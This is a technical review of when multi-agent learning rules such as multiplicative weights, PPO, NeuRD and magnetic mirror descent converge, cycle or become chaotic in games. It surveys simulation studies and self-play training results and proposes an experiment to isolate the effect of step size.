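| | Galla and Farmer | Sanders and colleagues | Pangallo and colleagues |
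|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 2 |
| Actions per player | 50 | 50, 12, 6 or 4 | 20 |
| Learning rule | discounted MWU, β = 0.01 | discounted MWU, β = 0.05 | six different rules |
| Runs | at least 10 games per setting | 500 random starts per setting | 1,000 games, 100 starts each |
| Test | Lyapunov exponents and attractor dimension | no settling or repetition within 500,000 rounds | convergence to a Nash equilibrium |

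The discounted rule is a special case of Experience-Weighted Attraction and works like the discounting in the two-route game. Players forget a fraction α of their log-odds each round, and β, called the intensity of choice, replaces η. Players respond to expected payoffs, so there is no noise.

Galla and Farmer found that play usually settles at a single fixed point if payoffs are strongly opposed and players forget quickly. With longer memory and less opposed payoffs, it ends in limit cycles or chaos. The attractors have the highest dimension when the payoff correlation Γ is about −0.6 and players forget almost nothing, but Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In the most complicated runs, the probability of an action can fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player uses it often. Sanders and colleagues also looked at positively correlated payoffs, where chaos is rare. With these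 payoffs and long memory, play usually settles at one of many fixed points, depending on where it starts.

### Why intensity of choice is not simply a step size

For small α and β, the outcome depends only on the ratio α/β. If both are divided by ten, the players follow almost the same path ten times as slowly. In theory, the stability threshold for two players with unrelated payoffs and very many actions is α/β = √e, or about 1.65, and play is stable only above it. Play with α = β = 0.01 is therefore unstable, and remains so if both are reduced to 0.001.

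Lowering β while α stays fixed does stabilize play, but it also changes what the players learn. At a fixed point, the forgotten part of the log-odds must equal what the latest payoffs add, so

log-odds = (β/α) × payoff difference

A lasting advantage of 1 makes the better action 2.7 times as likely as the other when α = β, but only 1.6 times as likely when β is half of α. So β acts as a pure step size only when α changes in proportion to it. With α held fixed, β also sets how closely players approach a best reply. As in the two-route game, the fixed points are then generally not Nash equilibria.

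Plain MWU has α = 0, so α/β is zero at every step size. In two-player zero-sum games, the theory predicts that play settles for any positive α/β but not at zero. This agrees with matching pennies, where MWU spirals outward but a little forgetting stops the spiral.

Galla and Farmer's simulations run in discrete rounds, but instability sets in close to where the continuous-time theory predicts. Overshooting from steps that are too long, which causes the instability in the two-route game, evidently contributes little at β = 0.01. The instability in these games comes mainly from players chasing one another, as in zero-sum games.

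Galla and Farmer compare their threshold with experiments on people, where pooled estimates give α/β of about 0.03. They conclude that human learning in games that are not zero-sum may well be in or near the chaotic region, but they warn that the experiments used games with few actions. Whether 0.03 is low or high also depends on the size of the payoffs, because doubling all payoffs doubles the ratio at which play becomes stable.

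They also conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. If the attractor is low-dimensional, a careful player could use past play to forecast the opponent and do better, which would change the dynamics. If it is high-dimensional, forecasting would require an unrealistic amount of data. This argument rules out forecasting from past patterns, but it does not show that every other learning rule would fail. Pangallo and colleagues found that convergence under the six rules they studied coincided only about 60% of the time on average, so a game in which one rule fails to converge may still be learnable by another.

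### Do more players mean more chaos?

For p players with unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues derive a stability threshold of

α/β = √(e(p−1))

The threshold rises with the number of players. In zero-sum games with three or more players, play can be chaotic over a range of positive α/β, whereas with two players this range shrinks to zero. The simulations show the same trend, although with five players and only four actions each, play settles at somewhat lower values of α/β than the theory predicts.

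Sanders and colleagues conclude that complex behavior may be the norm in complicated games with many players. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) repeats this conclusion, describing chaos as "even more prevalent" with more than two players. But the result depends on how the payoffs are scaled. Sanders and colleagues scale them so that, when all opponents play every action with equal probability, the payoffs of a player's actions have a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the number of players. Each of these payoffs is an average over all combinations of the opponents' actions. Adding players increases the number of combinations, so the payoffs for individual combinations must be larger to keep the standard deviation at 1.

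If individual payoffs instead keep a standard deviation of 1, the trend reverses. The last column of the table gives the formula's values on this scale for ten actions per player. These values are rough because the formula assumes very many actions.

| Players | Threshold for α/β, rescaled payoffs | Threshold for α/β, payoffs of fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.033 |
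| 10 | 4.95 | 0.00016 |

With ten players, each action's payoff is an average over a billion combinations of the opponents' actions. If the opponents mix evenly, all actions earn nearly the same, so players have almost no reason to favor one, and even very slow forgetting keeps them close to even play. Adding players makes chaos more likely only if each player's payoff differences do not shrink much as the group grows. This may hold in a market where a few large traders affect everyone, but it is less likely in a crowd whose effects average out.

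Even with rescaled payoffs, stable play in large groups is close to random. At the threshold, the logarithms of a player's action probabilities have a standard deviation of 1/√(p−1). With ten players this is 1/3, so most actions are within a factor of about 1.4 of the typical probability. If players respond more sharply than this, their play does not settle.

### Cycles of best replies

Pangallo and colleagues explain non-convergence with a much simpler process. Two players take turns, and each chooses the best reply to the other's last action. They eventually reach either a pure Nash equilibrium or a cycle. A game can contain several of each, and the study predicts how often learning fails from their relative size:

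predicted failure rate = C / (C + E)

where C is the number of actions per player that belong to cycles and E is the number of pure equilibria. A game with one equilibrium and one cycle that uses two actions per player has a predicted failure rate of 2/3.

The six learning rules in the test are reinforcement learning, fictitious play, the replicator equation, Experience-Weighted Attraction with and without noise, and a version in which players anticipate the opponent's next update. For each rule, the formula accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in failure rates between groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria. Fictitious play fails to converge less often than the formula predicts because it can reach mixed equilibria, which the best-reply process never does. Learning also fails to converge in some games without any cycle.

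Best-reply cycles become common as games get larger and more competitive. With two actions per player, counting the possible arrangements shows that one game in eight has a cycle if the payoffs are unrelated, and one in three if the game is zero-sum. With ten actions and a payoff correlation of −0.7, Pangallo and colleagues calculate that only 2.7% of games have no cycle. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, prove that the share of games that have a given number of pure equilibria and converge under best replies goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

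These percentages describe randomly drawn games, but people do not design markets or roads at random. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their approach with Robert May's work in ecology. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, which led ecologists to ask what makes real ones different. For games, one known difference is that some models of real situations have a potential function, which rules out best-reply cycles. The study lists road traffic among its examples of complicated and competitive games, but the standard model of traffic is a congestion game, which has a potential function. Randomly drawn payoffs would almost never produce such a game.

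This method misses the instability in the two-route game, which has no best-reply cycle when drivers change routes one at a time but becomes chaotic when they learn simultaneously with large steps. Best replies help predict whether players will cycle, but not whether large steps will make them overshoot.

### Networks and exploration

In many large systems, each agent interacts with only a few others. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which every node is a large population and every link is a set of two-player games. Agents use smooth regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(λ × average regret for not having chosen it).

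Because the regret is an average, round t enters with a weight of about 1/t, and the weight of each earlier round shrinks by about the same fraction. In the notation of the random-game studies, α is about 1/t and β is about λ/t. Steps shrink over time, but α/β stays at 1/λ. At high λ, agents nearly always choose the action that has looked best so far, and they explore more as λ falls.

Hu and colleagues prove convergence in the continuous-time limit for networks built from zero-sum interests and for networks with a potential function. In both, play approaches quantal response equilibria, where the log-odds of two actions equal λ times their payoff difference. Initial differences between agents in the same population also disappear, because the agents all face the same payoffs and their early experiences lose weight. Simulations of six types of game on three network structures agree with the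 theorems. In the long run, agents in these networks behave like Q-learning agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value and choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with those estimates.

The zero-sum result is compatible with the chaos that Sanders and colleagues found in random games with three or more players. In a network game, a player's payoff combines the payoffs from separate two-player games, while in the random games it depends jointly on all the players' actions.

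Without zero-sum interests or a potential function, the number of links matters. Suppose each player plays random two-player games with d neighbors, all payoffs are unrelated, and a player's total payoff is the sum over its links. Extending the calculation for random games to this case gives a threshold of

α/β = √(ed)

Among 100 players, the threshold is 3.3 if each has four neighbors and 16.4 if all are linked to each other. Sparse links and more exploration therefore both make it easier for play to settle. As with the number of players, the effect of links depends on how payoffs are scaled. If players average their payoffs over their links instead of adding them, the threshold becomes √(e/d), which falls from 0.82 with four neighbors to 0.17 with 99.

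### Long transients and coexisting attractors

A run that still looks irregular when a simulation stops might have settled later. Sanders and colleagues check play in batches of 10,000 rounds. They count a run as settled if no probability varies by more than 1% within a batch, and as a cycle if it keeps repeating to within 0.1%. They count a run as chaotic if it has done neither after 500,000 rounds, so this category can include very long cycles and transients that would have ended later. Sanders and colleagues saw such transients, especially when memory was long and payoffs were weakly positively correlated. They also computed Lyapunov exponents and say that most of the unsettled runs in competitive games are chaotic, but they do not present those results.

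Galla and Farmer measure the exponents and the attractor's dimension directly, which is better evidence of chaos. But they discard runs in which the estimated dimension has not stabilized after a million rounds. Only a small fraction of runs pass this test when the dimension is very high, so their averages underrepresent the most complicated behavior.

Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) show in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* how a long transient can arise. They take a single two-route game, with b = 0.3, and add a rare disruption such as a severe accident on route 1. Drivers share a belief about the risk and add this perceived risk to the cost of route 1. Each round, the belief moves a fraction k of the way towards the latest risk signal. Metaxas and Sapsis vary k and the effective step size a, and they classify a run as chaotic if the largest Lyapunov exponent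 is at least 0.01 and as regular if it is negative.

At k = 0.865, the equilibrium is the only attractor for small a. It coexists with a three-round cycle by a = 14.02 and with a chaotic attractor at a = 15.8. The model's equations imply that the equilibrium remains stable against small deviations until a is about 18.4, nearly twice the threshold of 9.5 without the risk belief. The belief thus makes the equilibrium more stable locally, but drivers who start far from it can still end up in chaos at step sizes below 18.4.

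This chaotic attractor disappears at about a = 15.89, but just above that value, runs can still look chaotic for a long time before they settle elsewhere. Metaxas and Sapsis find that the average length of these transients is proportional to (a − 15.89)^(−0.38), so it grows about 14-fold when a is a thousand times closer to the critical value. No fixed cut-off in run length can reliably separate permanent chaos from such transients. The detailed figures hold for one set of risk parameters, so they show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

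### Noisy learners and unequal learning rates

Noise makes these tests harder to interpret. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the recorded learning paths of agents that use Q-learning with neural networks. They train these agents on four two-player, two-action games and on a task in which three agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. They run each setting with eight random seeds.

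Only matching pennies gives a clearly positive Lyapunov exponent, 0.039, with an attractor dimension of about 1.15. A perfect cycle would have a dimension of 1, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the result as cycling. This is more plausible than chaos because they estimate the exponent from how quickly nearby points on a path separate, and random exploration separates such points even when the underlying motion is regular.

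The study varies how much agents value future rewards and how often they still choose at random at the end of training, but not the learning rate. In matching pennies, the agents cycle if they still occasionally choose at random, and reach a fixed point if they never do. That fixed point is unlikely to be the game's mixed equilibrium, because agents that never choose at random always take the action with the highest estimated value.

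Unequal learning rates can also determine where play settles. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents who repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness is the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. The agents start with random strategies and learn by gradient ascent rather than MWU, adding the learning rate times the payoff gradient to each probability.

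When every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, the population ends up constantly defecting, with payoffs near zero. When the rates range from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it ends up playing generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Each agent then earns about 0.5 per round, close to the maximum for the group.

Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only against opponents whose chance of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher after cooperation than after defection. At first there are too few such opponents, so all agents become less forgiving, and the fast learners also lose much of their reciprocity. Slow learners who started with high reciprocity keep most of it. By the time forgiveness has almost vanished, these slow learners reward cooperation strongly enough that the others gain by cooperating. When all agents learn at the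 same rate, they reach this stage with too little reciprocity left. If Wolfe and Plotkin start a population with unequal rates and equalize them only at this stage, at a low enough value, the population still goes on to cooperate.

They then disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations for each type of population. Those with unequal rates always returned to full reciprocity, while those with uniform rates never did. In groups of ten, however, outcomes were mixed over much of the range of costs and benefits. Adding a little random noise to the updates also brought a large population with uniform rates close to generous tit-for-tat, so unequal rates are not the only way to reach cooperation.

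## Self-play training of neural networks

Games like poker or Stratego have too many situations to store a separate list of action probabilities for each one. A neural network can instead take the situation as input and output the probabilities. In self-play, the network learns by playing against copies of itself.

This kind of training has two step sizes. One sets how far the action probabilities move in response to payoffs, as η does in MWU. The other is the learning rate of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. The stability results so far concern η, but the learning rate engineers usually report is the optimizer's.

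### MWU as a penalty on change

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The advantage Aᵢ of action i is its expected payoff minus the policy's average payoff in that situation. Estimates of the advantages come from games played with the old policy, so they become unreliable if the new policy is very different. Many training methods therefore penalize change. If p is the old policy in some situation, the new policy q maximizes

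Σᵢ qᵢAᵢ − (1/η) Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The second sum is the relative entropy from the new policy to the old one. To find the maximum, let Z = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ηAⱼ) and q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(ηAᵢ)/Z. Then ηAᵢ = ln(q*ᵢ/pᵢ) + ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

(1/η) ln Z − (1/η) Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/q*ᵢ)

Only the second term depends on q. It is a relative entropy, which is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the best new policy is q*. This update is MWU with payoffs instead of costs, since the average payoff cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The step size η is the inverse of the penalty's weight.

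The most widely used method of this type is proximal policy optimization (PPO). One version penalizes changes to the policy, as MWU does, but its penalty takes the old and new policies in the opposite order, as Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. The order makes no difference for small steps, but for large steps the PPO penalty keeps the new policy closer to the old one. For example, if two actions are equally likely and have advantages of 1 and −1, MWU with η = 1 raises the probability of the better action to 0.88, while PPO with this penalty raises it to 0.81.

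### From weights to probabilities

In practice, the optimizer makes only a few updates after each batch of games, so its learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves, as the penalty does. If the optimizer solved the penalized problem completely each time, its learning rate would affect only the computing time.

The same optimizer learning rate can produce very different steps in the game, as the default PPO settings in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. The Adam optimizer splits each batch of 1,024 moves into four parts and goes through the batch four times, which makes 16 updates at a learning rate of 0.00025. Adam rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate per update, whatever the gradient's size. If each of the 512 units in the last hidden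 layer has a value of 0.5 and all 16 updates push an action's output upward, changes to the last layer alone move that output by about 1, which multiplies the action's odds by 2.7. If the updates conflict, the output may hardly move.

Most PPO programs replace the penalty with clipping. An action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 10% more likely than under the old policy, as does an action with a negative advantage once it is 10% less likely. The action's probability in either case can still move further, because updates for other situations also affect it. Under clipping, given enough updates, an action with a small advantage moves as far as one with a large advantage, whereas MWU changes log-odds in proportion to the payoff difference.

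PPO implementations also commonly divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Doubling all payoffs then has no effect, whereas in MWU it is equivalent to doubling η. Near a mixed equilibrium, all actions in use earn nearly the same payoff, so this division magnifies the small differences that remain, including those due to chance.

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, unlike a table with a separate entry for each. When the optimizer raises an output in one situation, it changes the output in another by an amount proportional to the overlap of the two outputs' gradients, so the effective step size in a situation depends on how often that situation and similar ones occur.

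### Neural replicator dynamics

Even without a network, the standard policy gradient differs from MWU. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out the update for a policy that stores one number per action and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Each action's number changes by η × (its probability) × (its advantage). In MWU, the probability is absent from this product. With two actions, the policy gradient changes the log-odds by

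2ηp(1−p) × (payoff difference)

so its effective step is 0.5η at p = 0.5 and only about 0.02η at p = 0.99. This makes the rule slower to overshoot. If drivers in the two-route game learned this way, the equilibrium would be stable up to an effective step size of 1/(b(1−b))², which is 16 for equal routes and 123 for b = 0.9. The MWU thresholds are 8 and 22.

The policy gradient is slow to return to an action it has almost stopped playing. Hennes and colleagues show this in a version of matching pennies with a third action that always loses. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy gradient's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the step size is tuned separately for each game length, while MWU's regret stays constant. A large step is harmless here because the opponent does not react to the learner.

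Neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD, removes the extra factor by skipping the derivative of the softmax function. In a single situation with exact payoffs, it is identical to MWU. With a neural network, it adjusts the network's weights so that the outputs move towards the values MWU would give them.

Experiments with such methods usually measure distance from equilibrium by exploitability, which is half the exploitability gap described earlier. It equals the average payoff of a perfectly informed opponent who plays each side half of the time. In matching pennies, if the two players choose heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, exploitability is 0.1. Hennes and colleagues report the whole gap instead.

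Hennes and colleagues tried nine step sizes from 0.5 to 4 in a tabular version of Leduc poker with 936 distinguishable situations. NeuRD came closer to equilibrium than the policy gradient, and faster. However, they measured the average policy, which can approach equilibrium while the latest policy circles around it. They also plotted the results for all step sizes as a single band, so readers cannot see the effect of η.

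Their neural-network experiments use Leduc poker, the simpler Kuhn poker and a bidding game called Goofspiel, with 40 random initializations each. They sometimes reversed all rewards midway through training to make learning harder. NeuRD reached lower exploitability than the policy gradient in all three games and was less sensitive to the strength of an entropy penalty that pulls the policy towards giving all actions equal probability. The policy's learning rate was 0.002 throughout, so the experiments compare two update rules and several penalties but not several step sizes.

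### Tying the step to the regularization

The entropy penalty came from earlier work by Julien Perolat and colleagues, who in 2021 used it to make play in zero-sum games converge instead of cycling endlessly. Their method, regularized Nash dynamics, penalizes players for departing from a reference policy and periodically updates that policy to match what the players have learned. Once the players' policies match the reference, the penalty has no effect, so play can settle at an equilibrium of the original game. In 2022 the same group used the method to train DeepNash, an agent that plays Stratego, where players cannot see the ranks of the opponent's pieces. According to Sokota and colleagues, the 2021 convergence theorem is for continuous time, so it gives no limit on the step size.

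Sokota and colleagues supply such a limit for a closely related rule, magnetic mirror descent (MMD). It maximizes expected payoff minus two penalties: one of weight 1/η for moving away from the old policy, and one of weight α for being far from a fixed reference policy, called the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, then with two actions

new log-odds = (old log-odds + η × payoff difference) / (1 + αη)

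This is MWU with discounting, in which the players forget a fraction αη/(1+αη) of their log-odds each round. Their strategies can stay constant only at a quantal response equilibrium, where the log-odds equal the payoff difference divided by α.

Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. If L is the largest payoff in absolute value, MMD converges when

η ≤ α/L²

and relative entropy to the equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of at least 1+αη per round. As α goes to zero, so does the largest step the theorem allows. This agrees with the behavior of plain MWU, which spirals outward in matching pennies at every fixed step size.

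Matching pennies also shows how tight the condition is. Without the magnet, each round multiplies a small distance from equilibrium by √(1+η²). With it, the factor becomes

√(1+η²) / (1+αη)

For α below 1, this is less than 1 when η is below 2α/(1−α²), about twice the theorem's limit. Convergence is fastest at η = α, where the theorem also gives the correct speed. The next table uses α = 0.1. Its last column shows the results when an independent random error with standard deviation 1 is added to each player's payoff difference in every round.

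| Step size η | Distance from equilibrium without noise | Standard deviation of log-odds with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | halves in 7,000 rounds | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | halves in 730 rounds | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | halves in 139 rounds | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | halves in 3,600 rounds | too large for a linear estimate |
| 0.3 | doubles in 51 rounds | no stable value |

The best step size is α when payoffs are exact, but a much smaller one is better when they are noisy. At η = 0.1, the noise alone regularly moves each player's probability of heads to about 0.27 or 0.73.

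At the resting point with a uniform magnet, each player's policy maximizes payoff plus α times entropy. Entropy is at most ln n, where n is the number of actions, so neither player can gain more than α ln n by deviating. A smaller α therefore gives a more accurate solution, but it also requires a smaller step, so the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/α².

### Experiments with MMD

Sokota and colleagues tested the theorem on four payoff matrices from the board game Diplomacy, the largest of them 50 by 50. MMD converged with the step size at the theoretical limit, and converged faster at larger steps. Their scaling of the payoffs to between 0 and 1 helps explain this. On that scale, the payoff differences in matching pennies are half as large as before, but L is still 1, so the best step is 4α instead of α.

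In games with several moves, they applied the rule separately in each situation. This version has no convergence proof, but it converged in four small games with η = α/10. To approach a Nash equilibrium, they then reduced η and α together, usually in proportion to 1/√t in round t. The results were competitive with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games, which minimizes regret in every situation and returns an average policy. In Leduc poker, MMD needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to match the best exploitability that Perolat's group reported after 200,000 iterations.

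The settings changed considerably when players saw only the payoff of their chosen action. In three of the Diplomacy games, Sokota and colleagues set η to a hundredth of α for the noisiest payoff estimates. For a less noisy but slightly biased estimate, they set it to a tenth of α. They chose these values by hand, not through a systematic test, but the values agree with the table above.

For neural networks, the researchers modified a PPO program and lowered both η and α to 0.05 over 10 million moves. They kept the two equal, which is the theorem's limit for games where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. They tested the program on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3-by-3 Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In both games, players cannot see their opponent's moves. To estimate exploitability, the researchers trained a separate network to beat the finished policy. Such estimates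 can be too low because the trained opponent may miss weaknesses.

| Policy | Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, 1 million moves | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| PPO, 10 million moves | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MMD, 1 million moves | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MMD, 10 million moves | 0.20 | 0.15 |

An exploitability of 1 means the trained opponent won every game. Ten times as much training did not improve PPO in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and made it worse in Dark Hex. But the comparison with MMD changes several things at once, because Sokota and colleagues tuned η and α for MMD and left PPO at its default settings, which include a penalty on policy change but no reward for entropy.

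### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, suspected that PPO was badly tuned rather than unsuitable. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with between 6 and 27 million situations: Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn.

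They then compared seven methods. PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD are general policy-gradient methods. The others are regularized Nash dynamics; NFSP, which is based on fictitious play; PSRO, which trains best replies to mixtures of its own earlier policies; and ESCHER, which is based on CFR. For each method and game, the researchers drew 50 random combinations of settings and ran each three times for 10 million moves. They ran the best five combinations ten more times with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs.

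The three general methods did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and regularized Nash dynamics sometimes matched them but usually did worse, PSRO had only sporadic success in one game, and ESCHER was never competitive. Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of each older approach and that better settings may exist outside the ranges they searched.

The settings that worked best had far more entropy regularization than usual. On average, exploitability was lowest when the weight of the entropy reward was between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. The earlier failures of PPO may therefore be due mainly to settings designed for single-agent tasks, where a nearly deterministic policy is often best.

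The study provides less information about step size, although the researchers varied several settings that affect it. The optimizer's learning rate for PPO ranged from 0.00003 to 0.002, and they also varied the number of passes over each batch, the clipping limit and, for MMD, the penalty on change. They drew all these settings independently, so the average effect of the learning rate could be estimated from their runs. They plot exploitability against the entropy weight but not against the learning rate.

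Even such a plot would not show the effect of the game's η. In their MMD, the penalty on policy change has a default weight of 0.05, which corresponds to η = 20. With the default α of 0.05 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the theorem would allow an η of at most 0.05. This version of MMD also keeps PPO's clipping, so clipping and the small number of updates probably limit the step much more than the penalty does. PPO did about as well without the penalty, which supports this.

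Two other features of the runs hide instability. The default program lowers the learning rate during training, so a policy may stop changing at the end without having converged. Preliminary experiments also suggested that exploitability was still falling after 10 million moves for every method, so a larger learning rate could look better simply because it makes more progress in the available time.

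### Cooperation and language models

Self-play has a different problem in cooperative games, where partners who train together learn to avoid each other's weaknesses instead of exposing them. Training against adversaries can expose these weaknesses, but an adversary in a cooperative game can succeed by sabotaging the task. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore require each adversary to play a best reply to some possible partner. A second set of agents, called manipulators, acts as these partners and steers what the adversaries learn.

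The method has three step sizes. The manipulators first simulate an update of the other agents with step size α₁, then update their own policies with step size α₂. The other agents then make their real update with step size α₃. With one simulated update, the manipulators' influence on the others is proportional to α₁, so the manipulators' effective learning speed depends on the product of α₁ and α₂. If α₁ and α₃ differ, the manipulators prepare for a change of the wrong size.

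Rotation can also return in this setting. In an example by Lauffer and colleagues, the underlying game is cooperative, but the training problem resembles matching pennies because the agent in training does well if it matches its partner, while the rational adversary prefers a mismatch. The only equilibrium is an even mix of two actions.

Some methods train a language model through an explicit game between responses, in which the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a judge picks the better one. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, seeks an equilibrium of this game with an added penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model has the same role as the magnet in MMD. Self-play preference optimization, which Yue Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is based directly on MWU. It trains the model to raise the log-probability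 of a response in proportion to how often that response beats the model's current ones.

Preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so rotation is possible here too. A run of a few rounds would reveal little about the rotation, since one loop in matching pennies takes 63 rounds at η = 0.1.

In these games an action is a whole response, but PPO for language models usually clips the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), so small changes to each token can compound into a very large step in the game. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as likely.

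### Why does self-play become unstable?

Self-play training of neural networks may fail to converge to an equilibrium for at least four reasons: the steps overshoot the equilibrium, the policies rotate around it, the gradients are noisy, or the network can't represent or learn the right policy everywhere.

The importance of entropy in the experiments suggests that the main problem is rotation rather than overshooting. If it were overshooting, more entropy would help little, while smaller steps would help a lot. In the two-route game, where instability comes from overshooting, a uniform magnet raises the limit on the local gain only from 2 to 2 + αη, which is 2.05 for α = 0.05 and η = 1. In matching pennies, where no step size is stable without the magnet, the same α makes every step size below 0.1 stable.

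PPO's failure in the experiments of Sokota and colleagues fits this explanation. There, PPO had a penalty on policy change but no entropy reward, and it did not improve with training. When Rudolph and colleagues added enough entropy, PPO did well, though they limited the step in a different way. This evidence is only suggestive, because the default penalty may have been too weak to prevent overshooting.

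Entropy could also help for reasons unrelated to rotation. It keeps the agent trying unlikely actions, which improves the payoff estimates, and it keeps the policy away from deterministic play, which is easy to exploit in games with hidden information. But avoiding deterministic play can't be the whole explanation, because uniformly random play has an exploitability of about 0.75 in the two games where MMD reaches 0.15 to 0.20.

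Noise also matters, as the much smaller ratios of η to α for sampled payoffs suggest, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the network. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of CFR with exact payoffs and a separate table entry for every situation reaches an exploitability of 0.0004 after 512 iterations. The networks are far more exploitable, but they also learn from sampled games, so the difference could come from noise, approximation errors or too little training.

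Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared deep Q-learning with simpler table-based rules. With small learning rates, the simpler rules stayed close to the replicator path, whereas the networks produced expanding cycles in matching pennies. The researchers attribute such differences to the extra randomness of network training. Expanding cycles alone are weak evidence for this, since MWU produces them with exact payoffs and no network, and a larger effective step would make them expand faster.

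The cycling faded as agents put more weight on future rewards. In a repeated one-shot game, this weight does not affect which action is better, but it can inflate the values the network must learn, by a factor of up to 100 when the discount factor is 0.99. The network must then detect the same payoff difference between much larger numbers. If this is why the cycling faded, approximation errors can suppress cycles as well as cause them, and a policy that has stopped cycling is not necessarily close to equilibrium.

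### An experiment that would isolate the step size

None of these neural-network experiments varies the game's step size while holding everything else constant.

| Experiment | Settings that affect the step | Other settings varied | Policy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennes and colleagues, table | η from 0.5 to 4 | none | average |
| Hennes and colleagues, networks | fixed | entropy penalty | latest |
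| Sokota and colleagues, networks | η, tuned | α, tuned together with η | latest |
| Rudolph and colleagues | optimizer's rate, passes, clipping, penalty | entropy weight, batch size | latest |
| Rudd-Jones and colleagues | fixed | discount factor, exploration | whole learning path |

A better experiment would use MMD without clipping or normalized advantages. On each batch, the optimizer would run until it had nearly solved the penalized problem, so that η would set the step size. To check this, the researchers would measure how far the log-odds moved. They would vary η and α separately, including α = 0, and repeat the runs with larger batches and larger networks. The optimizer's schedule would be the same in every run and would not shrink the game's step over time. Agents would not train against past policies, since that alone can damp cycles.

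They would save the policy at regular intervals and compute the exploitability of both the latest and the average policy. The four explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Pattern over successive updates | Effect of halving η | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshooting | probabilities jump back and forth | swings stop below a threshold | smaller η |
| Rotation | smooth loops, about 2π/η updates long in matching pennies | loops take twice as many updates | larger α relative to η |
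| Gradient noise | irregular scatter | variance roughly halves if η is well below α | larger batches |
| Approximation error | lasting bias or drift | little change | larger network or a table |

One useful control is to freeze the opponent and train only one player. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen but not when all are learning. Rotation should therefore disappear, while noise and approximation errors should remain. A second control is the ordinary version of 3-by-3 Dark Hex, in which Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player. That player does not need to mix, so if entropy helps mainly by stopping rotation, it should matter less here than in the other games.

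The experiment would need a manageable amount of processor time. The 7,000 runs by Rudolph and colleagues took 345,000 processor hours, or about 49 hours each. Testing six values of η, four of α, two batch sizes and two network sizes, with five random seeds for each combination, would take 480 runs per game. At the same time per run, each game would need about 24,000 processor hours, although solving the penalized problem more completely after each batch would take longer. Computing exact exploitability takes only 30 to 90 seconds per policy in most of these games, so the researchers could follow each run closely enough to see whether it circles, jumps or settles.
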